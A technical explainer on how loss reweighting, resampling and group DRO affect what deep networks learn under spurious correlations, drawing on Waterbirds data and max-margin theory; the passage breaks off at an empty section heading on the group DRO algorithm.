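# Reweighting and group-balancing methods for removing spurious correlations in deep networks

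## What do reweighting and group balancing change in training?

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and a property of the input that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. For example, an image classifier can rely on the background behind an object, and a text classifier can rely on single words that happen to occur with one label. Reweighting and group balancing are common remedies. Both make the rare examples in which the link fails count for more in training, either by multiplying their loss (the number that measures how wrong a prediction is) or by changing how often they appear. Neither requires a change to the network's architecture. Their effect on what the network learns is less obvious, because they change only the total loss that training minimises, and a network can reduce that loss in more than one way.

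The core feature is the property that determines the label both in training and in use, such as the shape of a bird. The spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, and a prediction rule that relies on it is called a shortcut. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which most images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. A classifier that detects drains will appear accurate on such data but miss the patients who have not been treated yet.

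### Groups, and the Waterbirds data

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from existing photographs onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training data, 95% of each kind appears on the matching background and 5% on the other.

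A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In the majority groups the background agrees with the bird, and in the minority groups it does not. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the counts:

| Group | Training images | Validation images |
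|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 133 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but gets all 240 minority images wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure almost completely, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the test accuracy on the group where it is lowest. The background rule scores zero on this measure. Real networks do better, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (a ResNet-50) on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy.

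The held-out images have a different make-up from the training images. In the validation and test splits each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, although landbirds still outnumber waterbirds. The validation split is a quarter of the size of the training split and yet holds more than twice as many waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues built it this way on purpose, to get reliable estimates for the rare groups and a stable basis for choosing training settings, and they warn that such tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. This matters for reading later results. A method that tunes or retrains on the Waterbirds validation split has evidence about the rare groups that the training split barely contains. (The collection also has some wrong labels, which Hill and colleagues leave in place, as is standard.)

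Three other benchmarks recur, none of which has this shift between splits.

- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious feature: about 94% of the blond people are women, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images.
- **CivilComments** consists of online comments, which the model must classify as toxic or not. The spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity such as a gender or a religion. The link is fairly weak here, since 16% of the training comments with such a mention are toxic, against 8% of the rest.
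- **MultiNLI** consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither. Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence are the spurious feature, and 76% of the training pairs that contain one are contradictions.

### Three objectives

A network with parameters $\theta$ has loss $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ on example $i$, which has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$. The $n$ training examples fall into $m$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$. Group $g$ has frequency $\hat p_g = n_g/n$ and average loss $\hat L_g(\theta)$.

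Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples:

$$\hat R_{\text{ERM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \hat p_g\, \hat L_g(\theta)$$

Each group's weight in the training objective is proportional to its size, so in Waterbirds, landbirds on land get 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land only 1.2%.

Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually one over the frequency of its group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use this form:

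$$\hat R_{\text{up}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{g} \hat L_g(\theta)$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of example $i$. The frequencies cancel, so every group has equal weight. Some researchers also divide the weights by $m$, which turns the sum into an average without changing the best $\theta$. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

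The idea comes from statistics, where its name is importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from the identity behind it. If the data come from a distribution $p$ and the quantity of interest is an average under another distribution $q$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} f(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)]$$

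If $p$ is the training mixture and $q$ is a mixture of equal groups, the weighted loss estimates the loss on a population in which the background does not predict the label. Weighting adds no images, so the estimate for waterbirds on land still comes from 56 examples.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$\hat R_{\text{DRO}}(\theta) = \max_{g}\ \hat L_g(\theta)$$

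Minimising the largest group loss also minimises the loss on the least favourable mixture of the groups, because the loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest of them. In practice, the algorithm keeps moving weight towards the groups with high loss during training.

Upweighting and group DRO sometimes lead to the same solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), then under mild conditions the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for the non-convex case Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 while every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them means solving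 the DRO problem first. Weighting each group by one over its frequency is a rule of thumb that gives groups equal influence, but a hard group can still end up with a much higher loss than an easy one.

### Changing the batches instead of the loss

Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the parameters a step in the opposite direction. Upsampling leaves the loss function unchanged but draws minority examples more often, so that batches contain the groups in equal numbers on average.

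In expectation this gives the same step as upweighting. Take one example at a time and use the weights that include the division by $m$, so that an example in group $g$ has weight $1/(m\hat p_g) = n/(m n_g)$. Upweighting draws each example with probability $1/n$, and its expected gradient is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{m\,n_{g_i}}\,\nabla \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g} \nabla \hat L_g(\theta)$$

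Upsampling first picks a group with probability $1/m$ and then an example within it with probability $1/n_g$, without any weight:

$$\sum_{g} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in g} \frac{1}{n_g}\,\nabla \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g} \nabla \hat L_g(\theta)$$

Upweighting and upsampling produce the same average step, but the steps vary more under upweighting. Upweighting produces long runs of small steps from majority examples with an occasional very large one from a minority example, whereas upsampling produces steps of ordinary size from both. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, derive the variance for two groups. In their formula, when a 90/10 data set is adjusted to match a 50/50 one, the squared minority gradient is multiplied by 0.5 under resampling and by 2.5 under reweighting.

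That can be enough to change where training ends. In one of their examples, a single parameter moves over a loss with two valleys, the deeper of which belongs to the underrepresented group. At a fairly large step size, the reweighted run can start beside the deeper valley and still leave it within a few steps, while the resampled run stays there. This is a toy problem, chosen so that the noise determines the outcome, but it is still a good reason not to treat the two methods as interchangeable just because their objectives match.

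Subsampling balances the data by discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds that leaves four groups of 56, or 224 images, under 5% of the training set. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows that with unlimited data, subsampling and upweighting have the same objective and hence the same minimisers. On a finite dataset they differ, because upweighting trains the network on all 4,795 images, while subsampling leaves out 4,571 of them.

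### When the weights matter, and when they cannot

In a small example, a training set has 900 majority images and 100 minority images, with each set split evenly between the two kinds of bird. Group weighting gives each set half of the total weight. The example compares a rule that uses only the background with a rule that uses only the bird's shape and is right on 85% of every group. It uses accuracy instead of loss to keep the arithmetic simple.

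| Rule | Majority images right | Minority images right | Score, ERM weighting | Score, group weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Shape only | 765 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 85% | 85% |
| Fits every image | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% |

The background rule scores five points higher than the shape rule under ERM weighting but 35 points lower under group weighting. Reversing the ranking doesn't require full balance. The background rule's score equals the majority's share of the total weight, so the shape rule scores higher as soon as that share drops below 85%.

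The last row covers an overparameterised network, one large enough to fit every training example. Such a network can score 100% under ERM weighting, group weighting, or any other weights. One might classify by shape and memorise the 150 images that the shape rule gets wrong, while another might classify by background and memorise the 100 minority images. If the memorised images don't help with any others, the first network will be right on about 85% of new images in every group, and the second will get almost all new minority images wrong. Both have perfect training scores under any weights, so changing the weights can't make training favour the first network over the second.

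Byrd and Lipton argue that a model too simple to fit its data must make mistakes, and the example weights determine where it makes them. A model that can fit everything doesn't face this trade-off. The same applies to group DRO, since a network with zero loss on every example also has zero loss on the worst group. Networks can fit all their training data in practice. The ResNet-50 with 60.0% worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds had classified every training image correctly, including those from minority groups.

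This argument is incomplete because the usual classification loss keeps shrinking after every prediction is right, as the network grows more confident. The weights therefore keep scaling the gradients and might still affect which perfect solution training reaches. Whether they do depends on the path that training takes, which the table doesn't show.

### Objective, decision rule and features

A balancing method could change the objective, the decision rule or the internal features, and claims about such methods often conflate the three. The objective is the quantity that training minimises. The decision rule is the trained network's mapping from inputs to labels. The internal features are the quantities the network computes from an input before its final layer turns them into a prediction.

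Every method described so far changes the objective, or at least the sample on which training evaluates it. The decision rule need not follow, as the last row of the table shows. And the decision rule can change while the features stay as they were. Izmailov and colleagues write a classifier as $h \circ e$, where the feature extractor $e$ turns an image into a list of numbers and the head $h$, typically a single linear layer, turns those numbers into a label. Suppose that $e$ supplies one number for shape and one for background, and that $h$ adds them up as

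$$\text{score}(x) = a \cdot \text{shape}(x) + b \cdot \text{background}(x)$$

Setting $b$ to zero removes the shortcut from the decision rule, but the extractor still computes the background as before. A different network might get the same test results because its extractor represents shape more accurately or no longer represents the background.

Worst-group accuracy can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it measures only the decision rule. To examine the features, Izmailov and colleagues freeze $e$, discard $h$, and fit a new linear layer on held-out data in which all groups are equally large. This is last-layer retraining, and the version with equal groups is called deep feature reweighting (DFR). If the new layer classifies the birds well in every group, the features already contained the information about shape. In some experiments they also fit a layer that predicts the spurious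 feature, to measure how much information about it remains. Both tests show what a linear layer can extract from the features, which may be more than the original network used.

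## Why can weights lose their effect once the training data are fitted?

Weights keep scaling the training steps after a network has fitted all its data, so their final effect depends on where those steps lead. For linear classifiers trained with logistic loss (the usual classification loss for two classes), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that ordinary gradient descent turns the boundary towards the maximum-margin classifier. Their argument also works when the examples are weighted, and any positive weights give the same limit.

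### Why gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

A linear classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives input $x_i$ the score $\theta^\top x_i$ and predicts its sign. If the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$, the margin $m_i = y_i\,\theta^\top x_i$ is positive when the prediction is right. Doubling $\theta$ doubles every margin without moving the boundary, so the distance from an example to the boundary is $m_i/\|\theta\|$. The maximum-margin classifier makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Equivalently, it is the shortest $\theta$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

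$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\theta^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly. When the margin $m$ is large, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is almost equal to $e^{-m}$, so we can use the exponential loss instead.

1. **The parameters grow without limit.** Moving $\theta$ in a direction that separates the data raises every margin and lowers every term of the loss. The gradient therefore can't be zero at any finite $\theta$. But gradient descent with small enough steps does drive the gradient to zero, which is possible only if $\|\theta\|$ and all the margins go to infinity.
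2. **The nearest examples take over the gradient.** Suppose that the direction of $\theta$ settles at $u$, so that $\theta \approx g\,u$ with $g$ growing. Example $i$ then contributes $e^{-g\,y_i u^\top x_i}\,y_i x_i$ to each step. If the nearest example has $y_i u^\top x_i = 1$ and another has 1.5, the coefficient of the other is 0.7% as large at $g=10$ and 0.005% as large at $g=20$. Only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, still count.
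3. **The limit is built from those examples.** Each late step is a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Earlier steps become negligible as $\theta$ grows, so the limiting direction is such a sum too. Rescaled so that the smallest margin is 1, it satisfies

$$\hat\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ y_i\hat\theta^\top x_i = 1$$

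These are the optimality conditions of the shortest-$\theta$ problem above. That problem is convex, so any $\theta$ that meets them is its solution.

This sketch assumes that the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues prove that it does, and that after $t$ steps $\theta(t) = \hat\theta\log t + \rho(t)$, where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm appears because the gradient shrinks like $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows more and more slowly. The loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$.

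### What a weight does to this argument

A positive weight $w_i$ on an exponential loss is the same as a fixed shift in the margin:

$$w_i\,e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log w_i)}$$

The shift stays fixed while the margins grow. In Waterbirds, the largest group weight is 62 times the smallest, which gives a shift of $\log 62 \approx 4.1$. If the more distant example in step 2 had 62 times the weight of the nearest one, its coefficient would be 42% of the nearest one's at $g=10$ but 0.3% at $g=20$.

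The optimality conditions don't contain the weights, so the limiting direction can't depend on them. The weights affect the bounded remainder instead. When the support vectors span the data, Soudry and colleagues show that the remainder tends to a $\tilde\theta$ with $\eta\,e^{-y_i\tilde\theta^\top x_i} = \alpha_i$ for each support vector, where $\eta$ is the step size. Putting $w_i$ in front of the exponential only adds $\log w_i$ to that example's margin. This amount stays fixed while the total margin keeps growing, so its relative effect shrinks.

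The weights have to be positive. A weight of zero removes an example and its constraint from the problem, so discarding data can change the limit even though no amount of downweighting can.

### Two points with a weight ratio of 16

A one-dimensional example shows both the effect and how it fades. A heavier point with weight 16 and label $-1$ lies at $-\tfrac12$, and a lighter one with weight 1 and label $+1$ lies at $+\tfrac12$. The classifier's score is $ax+b$. The two margins are $m_H = a/2 - b$ and $m_L = a/2 + b$, so their sum is $S = a$, and $b$ determines how they share it. For a given sum, the exponential loss is

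$$16\,e^{-m_H} + e^{-(S-m_H)}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $m_H$ to zero gives $16\,e^{-m_H} = e^{-m_L}$, and hence

$$m_H - m_L = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

The difference is the same whatever the scale. The position of the boundary depends on the ratio of the margins, however. Measured from the heavier point to the lighter one, the boundary lies at the fraction $m_H/S = \tfrac12 + \log 16/(2S)$:

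| Sum of margins | Heavier point's margin | Lighter point's margin | Position of the boundary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 85% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.39 | 3.61 | 64% | 0.054 |
| 100 | 51.39 | 48.61 | 51% | $1.5\times10^{-21}$ |

With equal weights the boundary would be at 50% in every row, which is also the maximum-margin solution. The weights thus move the boundary a long way early on and hardly at all in the end. But the end is very far off. Because the loss falls as $1/t$, getting from the second row to the third at a fixed step size takes about $3\times10^{19}$ times as many steps. (The points are symmetric around zero for a reason. As Soudry and colleagues point out, treating the offset $b$ as an ordinary parameter means that the limiting problem also keeps $b$ small, so for points far off centre the limit need not be the midpoint.)

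### The squared-loss counterpart

The squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta^\top x_i - y_i)^2$ has a finite minimum, so the argument about growing parameters doesn't apply. The weights drop out for a simpler reason, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) set out in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. A weighted gradient step is

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\theta(t)^\top x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

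Whatever the weights, each step is a combination of the training inputs. The parameters can therefore only reach points of the form $\theta(0) + \sum_i c_i x_i$. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, fitting all $n$ labels gives $n$ equations for the $n$ coefficients $c_i$, with exactly one solution. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $Y$ is the vector of labels, this solution is

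$$\theta^* = \theta(0) + X(X^\top X)^{-1}\big(Y - X^\top\theta(0)\big)$$

The final solution depends on the starting point but not on the weights. If training starts at zero, the solution is the shortest $\theta$ that fits the data. The weights still affect the path training takes to the solution and how fast it gets there.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss, and their parameters converged to the same point. The experiment is tiny, but that matters little because it illustrates an exact result.

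### Weighted training: speed and generalisation

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extend the maximum-margin results to weighted training, with weights anywhere between $1/M$ and $M$ for some constant $M$. For a linear classifier on separable data, they prove that the direction of $\theta(t)$ converges to the same maximum-margin direction for any such weights. Their bound on the remaining distance is, up to a constant factor,

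$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin (for $\theta$ of length 1), and $\alpha^*$ is the set of support-vector coefficients from step 3. Both $\alpha^*$ and the weights $w$ are scaled to sum to one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between $\alpha^*$ and $w$, and is zero when they are equal. Weights can therefore speed up convergence if they are large on the examples that become support vectors. In small synthetic experiments, a linear classifier reached the maximum margin sooner when examples with smaller margins had larger weights.

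The size of this benefit is less clear. If the support vectors in Waterbirds were exactly the 240 minority images, with equal coefficients, moving from equal weights to group weights would cut the divergence from 3.0 to 0.84. But $\log n$ would still add 8.5, and more unequal weights need a larger $M$. The result is also only an upper bound, and the appendix proves it for the squared distance, which gives a slower rate for the distance itself.

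If no linear classifier can separate the data, the weights keep their influence. Xu and colleagues split such data into a largest separable part and the rest. The weights determine a unique finite solution on the rest, while the separable part behaves as it does when all the data are separable. This agrees with the earlier point that weights determine where a model makes errors when it cannot avoid them.

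For neural networks the result is weaker. Xu and colleagues consider the parameters $\theta_\lambda$ that minimise the weighted loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^r$, and let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. They assume a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$ for some fixed $k$. The normalised margin $\tilde\gamma$ is the smallest margin after scaling the parameters to length 1, and $\gamma^*$ is now the largest value it can take. Their proof leads to

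$$\gamma^* - \tilde\gamma(\theta_\lambda) \le \frac{\log(1/w_{\min})}{\|\theta_\lambda\|^k}$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. As in the two-point example, this is the logarithm of a weight divided by a growing scale. It goes to zero as the penalty vanishes, so the limiting margin doesn't depend on the weights. But a linear problem has only one maximum-margin direction, whereas two networks can have the same smallest margin and still classify new images differently. Equal margins don't rule out that the weights influence which of these networks training finds.

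Xu and colleagues also give a generalisation bound for a finite training set. Let $\eta(x)$ now be the ratio of an input's probability density in the test population to its density in the training population. For a network with $H$ layers and any threshold $\gamma>0$, the test error is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\eta(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\big[\tilde m_i<\gamma\big] \;+\; \frac{C\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}+1}}{\gamma\,H^{(H-1)/2}\sqrt n} \;+\; \text{a small remainder}$$

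The sum counts training examples whose normalised margin $\tilde m_i$ is below the threshold, with more weight on examples that are more common in the test population. In the other term, $C$ is the length of the longest input, and $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how much the test population differs from the training population.

The training weights don't appear in this bound and affect it only through the margins that the network has reached when training stops. Once the network fits every example, setting $\gamma$ to its smallest normalised margin makes the sum zero, and weights help if they increase that margin within the available steps. With a higher $\gamma$, some examples count in the sum, and large margins on those with high $\eta(x_i)$ help. Group weights tend to increase these margins during a finite run.

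No choice of weights removes the factor $\sqrt{D_{\chi^2}+1}$. For a test population split equally among the four Waterbirds groups, $D_{\chi^2}+1$ equals $\sum_g (1/4)^2/\hat p_g$, or about 7.3. With the 4,795 training images, the second term is therefore as large as it would be with about 650 images drawn directly from the balanced population. Bounds of this kind are usually too loose to predict actual error rates, but the factor shows how much a shortage of minority images can hurt performance.

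### Weights that change during training

The argument so far doesn't cover group DRO, whose weights change with the losses at every step. Zhai and colleagues include it in a broader class called generalised reweighting. A method belongs to this class if, at each step, it gives the examples non-negative weights that sum to one and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The class also includes ERM and upweighting.

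For a linear model with squared loss and linearly independent inputs, the argument about combinations of inputs still holds when the weights change. If the training loss goes to zero, the model converges to the same solution as ERM from the same starting point. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss goes to zero if each weight converges to a positive constant and the steps are small enough. Under the same conditions, a linear model trained with logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin direction. In the six-image experiment, the group DRO weights converged to positive constants.

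They extend the squared-loss result to very wide networks by linearising them. With enough units per layer, the parameters barely move during training, and a first-order approximation around the starting point describes the output well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta(0)) + \big(\theta-\theta(0)\big)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta(0))$$

The approximation is a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients at the start of training. The hard part of the proof is showing that it stays accurate throughout training while the weights change. For any test input of length at most 1, the final outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks then differ by an amount of order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the layer width.

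This linearisation is a serious restriction when the question is what a network learns. The gradients at the start of training act as the features and stay fixed by construction, so neither the weights nor anything else about training can change them. The theorem is good evidence about decision rules built on fixed features, but it provides little evidence about networks that develop their features as they train.

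An explicit penalty on $\|\theta-\theta(0)\|^2$ makes the solution depend on the weights again, but Zhai and colleagues show that a mild penalty isn't enough. If a wide network's training loss (squared loss again) still falls below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the six-image experiment, all three methods still reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 10 led them to different solutions, but it also kept the training loss well above zero.

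Their result for logistic loss in wide networks requires such a penalty, because without one the parameters grow indefinitely and the linear approximation breaks down. If the training loss falls below $\varepsilon$, the network makes the same predictions as a fixed maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's score exceeds a constant times $(-\log 2\varepsilon)^{-1/2}$. This threshold shrinks slowly, falling by only 45% when $\varepsilon$ drops from 0.01 to 0.000001. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover inputs close to the boundary, which could easily include minority examples.

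### Which assumptions real training breaks

| Assumption | Where the theory needs it | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| The model separates the training data | Every result in which the weights drop out | Large networks usually meet it; small models, strong penalties and early stopping can break it |
| The weights are fixed, or converge to positive constants | The convergence results for generalised reweighting | Upweighting meets it; group DRO may or may not |
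| The network is linear, or wide enough to behave linearly | Agreement with ERM on new inputs | Networks that learn features break it |
| The network is homogeneous | The margin result for networks | Bias terms break it |
| Training uses plain gradient descent | The maximum-margin limit in its usual form | Adam and similar optimisers break it |
| Training continues without limit | All of the limits | Every real run breaks it |

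The condition on the network's form is probably the hardest to relax. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work that relaxes exact homogeneity to near homogeneity, so bias terms may not be a fundamental obstacle. A larger difficulty is that deep networks have no single maximum-margin solution. *ImpMIA* (2025) summarises the theory that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps takes a homogeneous network to a point that satisfies the optimality conditions of the margin problem. Because that problem is not convex for a network, such a point need not be the best solution, and there may be many such points. The example weights don't appear in the optimality conditions, but they affect the path of training and could affect which of these points the network reaches.

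Changing the optimiser can change the limit of training, but it does not appear to make that limit depend on the example weights. Soudry and colleagues found that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, left the limit unchanged, while Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, did not reach the same solution. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes the limit for Adam when each step uses all the data. This limit is also a maximum-margin classifier, but the length of $\theta$ is measured by its largest entry. On some datasets, Adam with one example per step reaches the usual limit instead. The margin problems that define these two limits do not contain example weights.

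Weights can still affect a network trained for a finite time, because they act most strongly before the limit. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on small photographs, the length of its last layer's parameter vector only doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000, from 13.6 to 27.5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). If the parameters grow that slowly, a fixed shift in the margins can remain noticeable throughout a normal training run.

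Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that class weights can help a network learn rare classes early in training. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 but could not tell the two rare ones apart until step 183. With class weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70.

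Their explanation uses a simplified model with squared loss, in which the feature vector of every training image is a free parameter. The time needed to learn a distinction is proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is its strength in the matrix of labels. If common classes have $R$ times as many images as rare ones, the distinction between common classes is $\sqrt R$ times stronger than the one between rare classes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency cancel this factor exactly, so the network learns both distinctions at the same time. Training reaches the same end point with or without weights. Because the model leaves out the images, it can't show whether a network that learns the rare examples sooner does so by using the bird or by memorising the examples.

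## Does the effect fade in real networks?

Example weights lose their influence in the limit of endless training, but real training runs end, so it matters how quickly the influence fades. Byrd and Lipton found that in image and text classifiers, weights affected predictions early in training but stopped mattering after enough epochs, unless the training also used L2 regularisation or batch normalisation. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern for group DRO, which gave consistently good results on minority groups only when something kept the network from fitting all its training data.

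### Cats and dogs with weights up to 256:1

Byrd and Lipton trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They multiplied the loss on one class or the other by 1/2, 1/4, ..., 1/256, which together with an unweighted setting gives 17 weightings from 1:256 to 256:1. For each weighting, they trained nine networks with different random seeds for 1,000 epochs. The most extreme ratio shifts the margins by $\log 256 \approx 5.5$, compared with 4.1 for the group weights in Waterbirds.

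The main measurement was the share of images that a network classified as dogs. Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. By the end, it had no clear relation to them, whether the images were test photographs of cats and dogs, photographs from the other eight classes, or random noise. The effect of more extreme weights took longer to fade, and the shares began to converge only long after the networks had classified every training image correctly. The result also held for networks that classified cars and trucks, and for training with Adam, which the original maximum-margin theory doesn't cover.

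Models with similar shares could still disagree about individual images, so Byrd and Lipton also compared the labels. Differently weighted models agreed on 82% of the test images, while models that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is for majority votes over nine seeds, which average out much of the randomness, and the second is for single runs. Majority votes would probably agree more often than single runs even if the weights still had some effect, so the comparison rules out a large remaining effect but not a small one.

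A photograph of a cat is hardly ever ambiguous, so the best possible classifier is the same under any class weights, and perhaps the weights in this experiment had nothing to change. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. A typical dog photograph then has a 95% chance of the label "dog" and a 5% chance of the label "cat". Once the weight on cats is more than 19 times the weight on dogs, the classifier with the lowest weighted error on new data of this kind would call every image a cat. But the trained networks could still fit all the training labels, including the flipped ones, and the weights had little effect on their predictions.

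Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded here too, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs. Likewise, when they weighted one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to match a test set with different class frequencies, the weights improved test accuracy at first, but the benefit then faded, taking as many as 200 epochs in some networks. An earlier study of the same correction had stopped after 10 epochs. Weights can therefore look effective in ordinary practice because training stops before their effect has faded.

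In a small replication on cats and dogs with three seeds, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) similarly found that the effect had disappeared by about epoch 230.

All of these weights were class weights, and the data contained no planted shortcut. A class weight favours one answer over the other but leaves the make-up of each class unchanged. If 95% of the dog photographs showed grass, the ones with grass would carry 95% of the weight on dogs, however large that weight was. Group weights would cut their share to half, making grass useless as a clue. The experiments are good evidence that weights stop moving the decision boundary, but they don't test whether a network stops using a shortcut.

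### Why L2 regularisation is an exception and dropout is not

L2 regularisation adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. This stops the parameters from growing without limit, because beyond some point further growth increases the penalty more than it reduces the rest of the loss. The margins then stay finite, and the fixed shift that a weight causes remains visible.

The earlier example of two points with a weight ratio of 16 makes this concrete. There the classifier's slope $a$ equals the sum of the two margins, and the best offset for a given $a$ leaves an exponential loss of $8e^{-a/2}$. Adding a penalty $\lambda a^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

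$$4\,e^{-a/2} = 2\lambda a$$

This equation fixes the sum of the margins, and with it the boundary, measured as before from the heavier point to the lighter one:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Sum of margins | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 14.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 172% (the lighter point is misclassified) |

The penalty determines how much effect a weight of 16 has, but it doesn't favour either point by itself, since equal weights would still give 50%.

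In the experiments on cats and dogs, an L2 penalty of 0.001 restored part of the effect of the weights. Dropout did not, although people often use the two methods for the same purpose. Dropout sets a random half of the hidden units to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any single unit. But it does not penalize large parameters, so a network that classifies correctly with half its units missing can still reduce its loss by scaling up its parameters. Vo replicated both results when the classes were equally large. When one class had fewer images, the L2 penalty restored none of the effect, and Vo has no firm explanation.

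The effect of batch normalisation is harder to explain. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard range over each batch, so that enlarging a layer's parameters no longer enlarges its output. Byrd and Lipton found that a residual network with batch normalisation (a ResNet, like the standard network used on Waterbirds) still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, and that the response vanished when they removed the normalisation. But batch normalisation doesn't apply to the final layer, where the parameters did become large, as did the network's outputs. Byrd and Lipton therefore suspect a mechanism other than limited growth, but leave the question open.

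### The group DRO algorithm

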